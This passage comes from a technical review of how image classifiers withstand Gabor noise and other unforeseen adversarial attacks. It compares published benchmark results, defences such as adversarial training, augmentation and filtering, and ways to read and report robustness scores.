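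The 2023 version also favours L2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks at three budgets for each norm:

| Training attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L∞ | 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| L2 | 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L2 | 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| L2 | 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

Here a larger L∞ budget always helped. This is consistent with the 2019 result, because the budgets here stop at 8/255 and the 2019 decline began above that. The results for the weakest L∞ and L2 defences are identical to the decimal, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

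The strongest L2-trained network has a higher UA2 than the strongest L∞-trained one entirely because of the JPEG attack. Under that attack, the L2-trained network has 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one has 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively. L2 training may help more against JPEG because the transform used in JPEG compression roughly preserves a perturbation's L2 norm but can concentrate the perturbation in a few pixels, which L∞ training doesn't prepare a network for.

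The result also depends on the training data. On CIFAR-10, L2 training had a UA2 of 45.8% and L∞ training 41.5%. With smaller training budgets and a training set a thousand times larger, made by an image generator, the scores were 51.2% and 51.5%. The evidence for Kaufmann and colleagues' general recommendation of L2 training is therefore weaker than it looks from the headline scores, at least for noise such as Gabor, where the best L2-trained ResNet-50 was only 2.5% accurate.

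### Swin and ResNet-50

The largest disagreements between L∞ and Gabor scores are between different architectures. Swin is a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. In these results from Kaufmann and colleagues, the L∞ column is accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Clean | L∞ | Gabor | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
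| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 19.5% | 25.8% |

Swin-base fails on every image under the L∞ attack but still classifies about a third of the Gabor images correctly. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 does better under the L∞ attack but worse on the Gabor images. Swin-base is more robust to Gabor noise than every L∞-trained network in the table, which an L∞ score alone would not show.

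The contrast does not show that L∞ training harms robustness to Gabor noise, because Swin-base and the ResNet-50 also differ in architecture and by about 31 points in clean accuracy. In a fairer comparison, between the two ResNet-50s, L∞ training raised accuracy from 0.0% to 38.9% under the L∞ attack but only from 0.9% to 1.2% under Gabor noise. This is good evidence that the defence gave almost no protection against Gabor noise of this strength.

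L∞ training might have helped against weaker stripes, but both ResNet-50s had accuracy too close to zero for this test to show it. In the separate experiment on 1,000 photographs, where the Gabor attack did less damage, an L∞-trained Swin-small kept 47.8% accuracy, more than any of the three undefended networks.

The paper gives conflicting figures for DINOv2, its best model. Accuracy under the L∞ attack is 27.7% in a short table of highlighted models but 15.3% in the main results, and UA2 is 27.2% in the first and 27.7% in the second. The AutoAttack comparison also gives 15.3% for PGD, so that figure is probably right, and the 27.7% L∞ accuracy may be a UA2 value in the wrong column. The conflict matters little for the comparison with Swin-base, because AutoAttack's methods reduced DINOv2's L∞ accuracy to 0.0%. DINOv2 is another model that fails completely within the L∞ budget but keeps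 29.9% accuracy under the Gabor attack.

### Both kinds of attack on the same networks in 2025

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, attacked the same networks with L∞ and L2 perturbations, the eight core attacks of the 2023 ImageNet-UA, and two others. StAdv moves pixels slightly to warp the image, and ReColor shifts its colours. The networks were wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10:

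| Attack | L2-trained network | L∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| L2 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| L∞ | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| Gabor | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Pixel | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| ReColor | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Worst of all twelve attacks | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The Gabor attack shows little here that the L∞ attack doesn't. Both networks do better under Gabor noise than under the L∞ attack, and their scores differ by only 2 points under Gabor noise but by nearly 22 under L∞. On ImageNet, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 did far worse under Gabor noise. The two experiments differ in image size, architecture, number of classes and Gabor strength, so a Gabor score on one dataset is a poor predictor of the score on another.

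StAdv, which warps the image, exposes the most serious weakness. A tester who added only Gabor noise to the usual L∞ attack would have missed it. The last row counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, and both networks almost always fail this test.

Dai and colleagues also prove a limit on how far results under two attacks can differ. Let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the greatest distances that the attacks can move the network's class scores for image x away from their clean values. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the expected losses under the attacks, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the larger, then with high probability

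$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le M_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

$M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and D accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images n grows. Two attacks can therefore have very different effects only if at least one moves the class scores far. A tester can't use the theorem to predict Gabor robustness from an L∞ test, because the bound includes how far the Gabor attack moves the scores, which the L∞ test doesn't measure.

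Another experiment in the paper gave a result similar to the 2019 finding about mUAR. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to L∞ training for changes in class scores under uniform random noise. Accuracy under the L∞ attack fell from 51.0% to 40.6%, but mean accuracy over the other eleven attacks rose from 48.4% to 52.6%. Most of the gain came from StAdv and ReColor, with accuracy under StAdv rising from 6.3% to 42.3%. Accuracy under Gabor noise fell by about 2 points, so a tester who used only L∞ and Gabor attacks would have judged the penalty harmful.

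### What gradient attacks find that textures cannot

Gabor patterns, which have only four parameters, can miss errors that attacks on single images find with a much smaller budget. For 3.8% of images, none of 1,000 Gabor patterns at an ε of 16 caused an undefended ResNet-50 to make an error. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, PGD with a quarter of that budget reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.0%.

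The gradient has a large advantage over random search with 1,000 latent values and a larger one with 150,528 pixel values. If the gradient has the same size at every pixel value, white noise typically has 0.26% of the effect of the best small perturbation within the same L∞ limit.

A texture can be much more harmful than white noise and still be far from the worst case. For example, a texture that matched the gradient's sign at 55% of the values would reach 10% of the maximum effect, because the mismatches would cancel the rest. That is nearly 40 times the typical effect of white noise, but a gradient attack could do the same with a tenth of the texture's perturbation budget.

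The ensemble adversarially trained network seems to resist textures on 27.3% of images, where it made no error under any of the 1,000 Gabor patterns. That result can't establish that those images are safe, since nearly all the perturbations within the budget are outside the Gabor family.

A gradient attack can also target a particular wrong class, as the attacks of Kang and colleagues do. Co and colleagues think an attacker could use a texture to target a few classes, such as "window screen" or "brain coral", but the available targets depend on the kind of noise. Random stripes would be of little use to an attacker who needs a network to mistake a stop sign for one particular other sign.

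## Does training on such noise bring general robustness?

Training a network on one kind of noise usually gives it some protection against other kinds, but much less than against the noise it trained on. Heavier training can make it weaker against other kinds. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, training on two attacks at once raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Some methods that never use the test patterns have raised scores on the 2023 version by several points, mostly on the small images of CIFAR-10. If a network has trained on Gabor noise, passing a Gabor test is therefore little evidence that it is robust to other kinds of noise.

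### Training on one attack, testing on the rest

OpenAI's *Transfer of adversarial robustness between perturbation types* (2019), a forerunner of ImageNet-UA, tested adversarially trained networks against 32 attacks of five types. Robustness to one type did not always bring robustness to another, and sometimes reduced it. Kang and colleagues extended the comparison by testing each of 87 adversarially trained networks against all 87 attacks in a set covering ten types of distortion at several sizes.

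L2 training, which uses no stripes, substantially improved networks' scores against Gabor noise. But training on Gabor noise did not protect networks well against Fog, although both attacks lay a texture over the whole picture. Kang and colleagues got a high UAR against Fog only by training on Fog itself.

Kang and colleagues also found that scores against Fog, Gabor and Snow are highly correlated, which is compatible with this result. Scores can rise and fall together even when they are much higher on one attack than on another. For example, three defences with scores of 10, 15 and 20 on Fog and 30, 45 and 60 on Gabor noise would have a perfect correlation. Kang and colleagues also left out networks trained on either attack in a pair, so the correlation between Fog and Gabor scores is not evidence of how a Gabor-trained network does on Fog. Each correlation is based on only seven defences.

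L1 and Elastic training show how uneven the transfer can be:

| Training attack and size | UAR against the same attack | UAR(L∞) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, 76,500 | 70 | 50 |
| L1, 153,000 | 81 | 54 |
| L1, 306,000 | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic, 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic, 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, 8 | 91 | 31 |

An ordinary network has a UAR(L∞) of 7.3, so even training on warped images helps against changes to pixel values. But heavier Elastic training raised the Elastic score by 23 points and lowered the L∞ score by 6. Under L1 training, both scores rose. OpenAI's summary of the 2019 benchmark includes a similar loss for L∞ training, where increasing the budget beyond 8 left accuracy about the same under the L∞ attack but lowered it under the L1 attack.

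Robustness may transfer less than these scores suggest. Kang and colleagues used 200 PGD steps in their attacks, but they cite an L∞-trained network that seemed robust to L2 attacks until other researchers attacked it with a million steps.

Robustness to an optimised attack can also differ from robustness to the ordinary version of the same effect. Kang and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-C images from the same 100 classes. Training against small distortions generally raised average accuracy, while training against large ones often lowered it, largely because clean accuracy fell. Heavier training against the JPEG attack improved networks' resistance to that attack but made them worse at recognising ordinary compressed photographs, though they still did better on those than networks without adversarial training.

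### Training on two attacks at once

In joint training, the program attacks each training image in two ways and updates the network on whichever version produces the larger loss. Kang and colleagues tried this with L∞ attacks combined with L2, L1 or Elastic attacks. The L2 combination gave the small gain in mUAR. The Elastic combination did worse than training on either attack alone:

| Training sizes | UAR(L∞), joint | UAR(L∞), L∞ only | UAR(Elastic), joint | UAR(Elastic), Elastic only |
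|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 4, Elastic 2 | 68 | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| L∞ 8, Elastic 4 | 35 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| L∞ 16, Elastic 8 | 69 | 89 | 43 | 91 |

The cause was overfitting. At the middle setting, the jointly trained network correctly classified about 90% of attacked training images, but only 35% of attacked validation images under L∞ and 74% under Elastic. A second run with a different random seed gave 47% under L∞ and 44% under Elastic. With L∞ training alone, the gap was much smaller, with 81% accuracy on training images and 74% on validation images. Because the results depend so much on the random seed, the individual joint scores in the table are only rough estimates.

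A larger network, ResNet-101, had slightly better validation accuracy but still overfitted. Joint training worked better at small distortion sizes, where it was almost as accurate as training on each attack alone. None of the combinations included Gabor noise, so these experiments do not rule out better results from a mixture of textures.

### Augmentation and pretraining

Data augmentation alters the training images without attacking the network. AugMix applies several random chains of ordinary operations to a photograph, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours, and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and the altered versions.

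In the 2019 benchmark, AugMix raised ResNet-50's Gabor UAR from 4.9 to 11.1, but the network still misclassified most of the images. The Gabor reference accuracies add up to 369.1, so a UAR of 11.1 corresponds to an average accuracy of 6.8% over the six sizes, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary network.

Kang and colleagues also tested Patch Gaussian, which adds white noise to a randomly placed square of each training image and leaves the rest clean so that the network can keep using fine detail. This seems less likely to help against broad stripes, because Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise made networks less robust at the lowest frequencies.

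The 2023 results show a similar limit for CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels. Kaufmann and colleagues found that CutMix raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy and increased its UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1%. Most of the UA2 gain came from Elastic, Wood and Pixel, while accuracy under Gabor noise rose only from 0.9% to 2.7%.

Pretraining can help more. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from the first ConvNeXt in its use of self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and in a new normalisation layer. At three model sizes, the second version improved on the first as follows:

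| Parameters | Clean accuracy, V1 → V2 | UA2, V1 → V2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 82.1% → 83.0% | 5.1% → 9.8% |
| 89 million | 83.8% → 84.9% | 9.7% → 14.9% |
| 198 million | 84.3% → 85.8% | 10.6% → 19.1% |

Clean accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points, so a general improvement in recognition can't directly account for gains of 5 to 8 points in UA2. The comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of the new layer. PGD may also overstate the robustness of undefended models here, as it did for DINOv2.

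### Combining augmentation with adversarial training

PixMix blends training images with fractals and other intricate pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training on CIFAR-10. They also tested a Meta Noise Generator (MNG), a network that learns which noise to add to the training images so that the classifier withstands several Lp attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
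| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| PixMix, on a much smaller network | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| L2, 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| MNG | 88.9% | 51.1% |

Adding PixMix to L∞ training improved both clean accuracy and UA2 at both budgets, which is unusual because defences that increase robustness often reduce clean accuracy. However, L2 training alone has a UA2 of 45.8%, slightly higher than PixMix with the smaller L∞ budget. The main advantage of that combination over L2 training is therefore its clean accuracy, which is about 9 points higher.

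The benefit from MNG depends on the baseline. Kaufmann and colleagues compare its 51.1% with a "best" Lp baseline of 21.4% in their main text, but their appendix lists an L∞-trained network at 39.8%. MNG's gain over the L2-trained network in the table above is 5.3 points. That is still a real improvement on this benchmark, and MNG's score is about the same as L∞ or L2 training achieved with a thousand times as many images.

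PixMix's fractals may also resemble some of the test textures, such as the rings of Wood or the polygons of Kaleidoscope, so part of its gain could come from training on similar patterns. PixMix follows the rules because it does not train on the test attacks, but their textures may be less unforeseen than the rules imply. Separate results for each attack would help, since an average over eight attacks can rise a lot with little change under Gabor noise.

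### Perceptual distance and variation regularisation

Ordinary adversarial training limits how much an attack can change pixel values. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) instead limits how different the original and altered images look to people, as estimated from the hidden layers of an image classifier. An attack under this limit can alter pixel values, colours or positions, so the network may train on a wider variety of changes.

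Variation regularisation (VR) adds a penalty for letting an attack spread the network's outputs apart. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, with h for the network's class scores and C(x) for the set of images the attack can make from x, the penalty for one image is

$$R_{\mathrm{VR}}(x)=\max_{x',x''\in C(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$$

Suppose a network has only one output, which is 0 for the clean image and can range from −3 to 1 under attack. The penalty is the distance between the two extremes, which is 4. Training can lower this penalty without information about future attacks, although the training attack alone determines which images are used to calculate it.

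Kaufmann and colleagues tested both methods with ResNet-50 on a 100-class version of their benchmark:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞ | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with VR | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT beat L2 training by only 1.2 points on UA2, but it also had higher clean accuracy. The paper's main text gives the best Lp baseline as 22.6%, which makes the gain look larger. Adding VR raised UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6. Both gains are small compared with the 22-point gap between ordinary and L2 training, and every network in the table still misclassifies most attacked images.

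### Filtering the input

A filter may remove the noise before the image reaches the network. The median filter that Co and colleagues added to Inception v3 helped less against Gabor noise than against Perlin noise.

A simple example suggests why wide stripes are harder to remove. Take a flat grey area with vertical stripes that oscillate between −12 and +12, and apply a median filter 3 pixels wide and 3 high:

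| Wavelength of the stripes | Values before filtering | Values after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 12, −6, −6, repeating | −6 everywhere |
| 8 pixels | 12, 8.5, 0, −8.5, −12, −8.5, 0, 8.5, repeating | 8.5, 8.5, 0, −8.5, −8.5, −8.5, 0, 8.5, repeating |

The filter removes the narrow stripes entirely but leaves the wide ones with about 70% of their height. A larger window would remove wider stripes, but also more of the photograph's detail. Denoisers trained on white noise may have a related weakness. They can remove grain because its neighbouring values are unrelated, but stripes have the kind of regularity they must preserve in real objects.

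A filter also has to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Co and colleagues measured average and median error rates for random patterns, so their results don't show what happens when an attacker searches for stripes that get through the filter. A suitable test would repeat the Bayesian optimisation with the filter in place and score the network's final answers. A gradient attack should also compute gradients through the filter. If the filter uses an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

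### Designs based on the visual cortex

Some researchers change the network's structure instead of its training images. VOneNet (Dapello and colleagues, 2020) puts a fixed bank of Gabor filters at the front of a classifier and adds random variation to their responses. The filters imitate cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that V1-like features that are not learned protect classifiers when combined with this kind of randomness.

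Such a design may not help against Gabor noise. A Gabor filter responds strongly to stripes of its own width and direction, and training cannot change a fixed filter to reduce this response. Later layers could still learn to discount it, and the randomness may help them do so. A test would need to vary the stripes' wavelength and direction to check whether errors peak where the noise matches the filters.

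Preble and colleagues put structured noise inside the network. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network normally.
2. Feed it clean images and modified versions of the same images, and record the difference in activations at one layer.
3. Compute the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each unit changes and which units change together.
4. Add random noise with that covariance to the layer's activations.
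5. Freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The noise is strongest in the directions in which the modification moves the activations most. Retraining should therefore teach the later layers to ignore those directions. (The noise is correlated across units rather than across pixels, so it need not look like stripes.)

The main experiments used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing 28 pixels wide. Preble and colleagues attacked the network with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With a budget of 0.10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and the same overall noise strength in every case, accuracy depended on where they added the noise:

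| Noise in the activations | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same variance for every unit, no correlations | 50% | 26% |
| Different variance for each unit, no correlations | 56% | 37% |
| Full covariance | 49% | 54% |

Correlated noise helped greatly in the second layer but not in the first. The best result in the table came from uncorrelated noise with different variances in the first layer, so noise does not always need structure to be useful. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

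The protection carried over between attacks, but not well between natural modifications. Covariances from three gradient attacks gave similar results against all the attacks tested, and a covariance computed from ordinary Gaussian noise did about as well against the gradient attacks. Noise matched to motion blur raised accuracy at blur severity 4 from 30% to 64%, but for most natural modifications, noise derived from a different modification gave little or no benefit.

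Gabor noise could behave like either group because it is an added perturbation, like the gradient attacks and Gaussian noise, but has large-scale structure, like many natural changes. Researchers could compute the covariance from Gabor noise and test the network on Perlin and Worley noise. If the protection carried over, they would have better evidence that the network had learned more than one kind of stripe. They would also need to test larger colour images, although Preble and colleagues report similar results with a vision transformer and CIFAR-10.

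Random activations make adversarial examples harder to find because the gradient changes from one run to the next. A strong test averages the gradient over many draws of the noise at each step, so that it measures the network's robustness rather than the effect of noisy gradients on the attack.

### Updating a defence as new attacks appear

Dai and colleagues assume that no initial defence will cover every future attack. They aim to withstand known attacks well, retain some robustness to a new one, and recover soon after it is discovered. Training a new network against every known attack whenever a new one appears would be slow, so they propose continual robust training. In their experiments, the initial training takes 100 passes through the data and each update takes 10.

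Updating the network can make it less robust to old attacks, especially if the update uses only the new attack. One alternative is to train on whichever known attack causes the largest loss for each image. Another is to pick one attack per batch, favoring those with higher recent errors. For instance, if three attacks have errors of 60%, 30% and 10%, they are picked with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

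Dai and colleagues add a penalty similar to VR, which they call adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR):

$$R_{\mathrm{ALR}}(x)=\max_{x'\in C(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

ALR measures the distance from the clean image's scores to the furthest attacked scores. In the example with outputs from −3 to 1, ALR is 3 and VR is 4. If the attack can also leave the image unchanged, VR is between one and two times ALR, inclusive.

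The bound on the difference between two attacks' losses is a reason to use this penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty will work. Initial training can directly limit how far the class scores move only under attacks the developer already has, so a new texture may still move them a long way.

In an experiment that introduced pixel changes (L2), warping (StAdv) and colour changes (ReColor) one after another, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of the three attacks by 5.48 percentage points. This is evidence of better protection against all three kinds of change, but it is not evidence of better protection against stripes. Random noise could replace the optimised penalty during initial training and still improve robustness to new attacks. But during updates, the optimised penalty was necessary to maintain robustness, and it raised worst-case accuracy by up to 7.85 points.

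The initial CIFAR-10 networks, trained only on L2 or L∞ attacks, already withstood Gabor noise far better than they withstood StAdv. For these networks, training on Gabor noise would be less urgent than training on StAdv, but Gabor noise would still be useful for checking that an update has not weakened their defence against other attacks.

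## How should a score be read?

A robustness score depends on what the tester counts, which patterns and photographs they use, and how they average the results. In the 2018 experiments by Co and colleagues, the same network under the same kind of noise had an error rate of 49.1%, an added error of 26.8 percentage points and a failure rate of 89.2%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

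### One result and its several numbers

The network is Inception v3, tested on 5,000 photographs with an ε of 16.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 22.3% | Errors on clean photographs |
| 27.0% | Errors when the median white-noise pattern covers every photograph |
| 49.1% | Errors when the median Gabor pattern covers every photograph |
| 89.2% | Photographs on which at least one of 1,000 Gabor patterns causes an error |

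The 49.1% error rate shows how often the network will be wrong under typical Gabor noise. It is 1.8 times the rate under white noise, but both rates include the errors the network makes on clean images. Subtracting those errors shows how much harm comes from the noise. Gabor noise adds 26.8 points and white noise adds 4.7, a ratio of 5.7.

The ratio is less reliable than the two differences because its denominator is small. If white noise really added 3.7 points, the ratio would be 7.2, and if it added 5.7 points, the ratio would be 4.7. The differences in points are therefore safer to report, with the ratio as a rough guide.

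A score can also be the drop in accuracy divided by the network's accuracy on clean photographs, which is 77.7% here. Measured this way, the median Gabor pattern reduces the number of correct answers by 34%, and white noise reduces it by 6%. This helps when comparing networks with different clean accuracies, since a network that starts at 50% can't lose more than 50 percentage points.

The 89.2% matters for an attacker who can try many patterns on the same photograph. Adjusting it for clean errors in the same way gives 86.1%, which matches the success rate Co and colleagues report for up to 1,000 random draws. Some photographs almost never fail, which is why 10.8% survived 1,000 attempts. If every photograph had an independent 49.1% chance of failing under each pattern, practically none would have survived.

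### Changed predictions and wrong predictions

The 2018 paper counts wrong predictions, and the 2019 workshop paper counts changed ones. The two counts differ only on photographs that the network gets wrong at the start or corrects under noise:

| Clean prediction | Prediction with noise | Changed? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | The same wrong class | No | Yes |
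| Wrong | Another wrong class | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | No |

If $E_0$ is the clean error rate and C is the share of changed predictions, the error rate under noise, E, must satisfy

$$|C-E_0|\;\le\;E\;\le\;C+E_0$$

The median Gabor pattern in the workshop paper changed 34.9% of Inception v3's predictions. Since the network's error rate on clean photographs is 22.3%, its error rate under that pattern could be anywhere from 12.6% to 57.2%. The lower end is unrealistic because the noise would have to correct every mistake the network makes on clean photographs, but the range is still too wide to convert the share of changed predictions into an error rate.

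White noise provides a real example of the gap. It changed 13.2% of Inception v3's predictions at an ε of 12, yet it added only 4.7 points to the error rate at the larger ε of 16. Most of the changes must therefore have been swaps between wrong classes, or new errors offset by corrections. (This assumes that the two papers used similar versions of the network, and photographs of similar difficulty.)

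The two Gabor results also differ in the budget and the range of stripes. To separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the measure, a tester would have to apply the same patterns at both budgets and record each photograph's true label and the network's predictions with and without the noise.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) similarly distinguishes a drop in performance from stability in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks. A drop in performance is a loss of correct answers, so measuring it requires labels. Stability means that the output stays the same under a specified perturbation, and a tester can measure it on unlabelled images. Counting changed predictions is therefore convenient for images collected where a network is in use, but a network that gives the same wrong answer with and without the perturbation also counts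 as stable.

Even a count of changed predictions combines opposite effects. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that corruption weakened support for right answers and moved some wrong answers unsteadily towards correction, but the overall rate of changed answers did not separate the two effects. A tester using Gabor noise can report the share of photographs whose predictions change from right to wrong alongside the share that change from wrong to right.

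### How precise is the 49.1%?

For one fixed pattern, the usual 95% margin of error for an error rate p on n photographs is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p at 0.491 and n at 5,000, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points. It describes how much the result would vary if the tester kept the pattern and drew another 5,000 photographs of the same kind. It doesn't account for a change of pattern. Error rates vary far more between patterns, spanning 13 points for the middle half of the Gabor patterns and 37 points for the full set.

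An estimate of the average harm from a whole family of patterns needs to allow for both kinds of variation. If the tester applies m random patterns to the same n random photographs, the standard error of the mean error rate is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of error rates between patterns and $\sigma_I$ is the standard deviation of failure rates between photographs. The quartiles for Inception v3 suggest a $\sigma_P$ of about 10 points. Photographs tend to fail either almost always or almost never, so $\sigma_I$ is large, and 40 points is a reasonable guess. A budget of 10,000 queries then gives these margins of error:

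| Patterns | Photographs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 19.6 points |
| 20 | 500 | 5.6 points |
| 25 | 400 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 8.1 points |

With only one pattern, the number of photographs barely affects the uncertainty in the score. With 100 patterns on 100 photographs, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of photographs. The best split under these assumptions is 25 patterns on 400 photographs, though the margin of error is still wide.

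*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses the same problem for tests of language models. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on a fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (accuracy over the wider population of similar questions). Generalised accuracy has wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

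Similarly, a tester can have enough evidence to say that one network withstands these 20 Gabor patterns better than another, but not enough to say the same about Gabor noise in general. Keller and colleagues recommend considering mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate the difficulty of each question and split the variation in scores into its sources. A similar model for Gabor tests would estimate a separate effect for each photograph and each pattern. Such models often assume that the effects follow a bell curve. That assumption would fit Inception ResNet v2 poorly, because the Gabor patterns fall into two groups for that network, one harmful and one fairly harmless.

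The mean error rate isn't enough to describe the results. If half of all patterns cause errors on 20% of photographs and the other half on 60%, the mean is 40%, even though no pattern has that error rate. A histogram of error rates would show the two groups. Where space is short, the mean, the quartiles and the 95th percentile are a good substitute.

The worst pattern is also worth reporting, but only together with the number of patterns tried. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a test of models that combine several media, averages accuracy over up to three random versions of each corruption and separately reports the worst version. If three Gabor patterns are drawn at random, there is a 58% chance that at least one comes from the most harmful quarter of the family. With 1,000 patterns, it is nearly certain. The maximum therefore tends to rise as more patterns are tried, while the 95th percentile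 stabilizes.

### The same stripes at different image sizes

In their workshop paper, Co and colleagues sampled wavelengths of up to 9 pixels for all three networks, although Inception v3 takes larger images than the other two. The broadest stripes therefore repeat about 25 times across the image for VGG-19 and ResNet-50 but 33 times for Inception v3. Relative to the objects in the photographs, these stripes are narrower for Inception v3 than for the other two.

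This may have made Inception v3 look somewhat more robust than it is. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 2018 paper allows wavelengths up to the full width of the image, whatever that width is, and Inception v3 still did better than the other two.

When images grow from 224 to 299 pixels wide, a tester should multiply the wavelength by 299/224 to keep the number of stripe cycles per image constant, so 8 pixels becomes about 10.7. But a filter in an early layer covers a fixed number of pixels, so the rescaled stripes match different filters. A study of early filters should therefore keep the wavelength in pixels constant, while a study of how stripes hide objects should keep the cycles per image constant. Reporting both numbers lets readers make either comparison.

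Resizing causes a further problem when the noise is added before preprocessing, as in an image that an attacker uploads. Suppose a photograph measures 500 by 375 pixels and has stripes 8 pixels apart. A common procedure shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224. The stripes are then about 5.5 pixels apart, and 41 of them cross the image, compared with 28 if they had stayed 8 pixels apart. Stripes that started less than about 2.9 pixels apart become too fine for the pixel grid, so they fade or reappear as a coarser pattern, depending on how the software resizes.

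Cropping doesn't change the stripes' wavelength, but it removes 43% of the shrunken photograph's area and any stripes in it. Testers should therefore state whether they added the noise before or after preprocessing, and measure the noise's size again at the network's input.

Resizing can also cause errors without any added noise. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, upsampling is among the most harmful of the 49 corruptions. The clean photographs in a Gabor test should therefore go through the same resizing as the noisy ones, or the added error will include errors caused by resizing rather than by the stripes.

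### Equal size and equal visibility

In the 2018 paper, longer Gabor wavelengths did more harm at the same ε. But broad stripes also tend to be easier to see, so they may not be the better choice for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

Co and colleagues suggest using frequency as an additional constraint. One way would be to find the height at which people just notice the stripes at each wavelength, and then test each wavelength at the same multiple of its own threshold. The result would depend on the viewing conditions, because visibility varies with the number of stripes per degree of the viewer's field of view. If 28 stripes cross a picture 10 centimetres wide, a viewer 57 centimetres away sees about 2.8 per degree, and a viewer twice as far away sees about 5.6.

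Equal visibility matters less for accidental noise, such as dirt on a lens, because nobody is trying to hide it. It makes more sense to test this noise at strengths that occur in practice.

### What a mean over attacks leaves out

In the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA by Kaufmann and colleagues, two vision transformers have similar UA2 scores. One is DINOv2 and the other is an ordinary ViT-base trained against L∞ attacks. Their accuracies under the eight attacks are very different:

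| Attack | DINOv2 | ViT-base, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3% | 52.6% |
| Elastic | 42.6% | 26.3% |
| Wood | 39.7% | 47.2% |
| Glitch | 17.7% | 13.8% |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2% | 8.1% |
| Pixel | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Snow | 14.2% | 27.1% |
| Gabor | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| Mean (UA2) | 27.7% | 25.8% |

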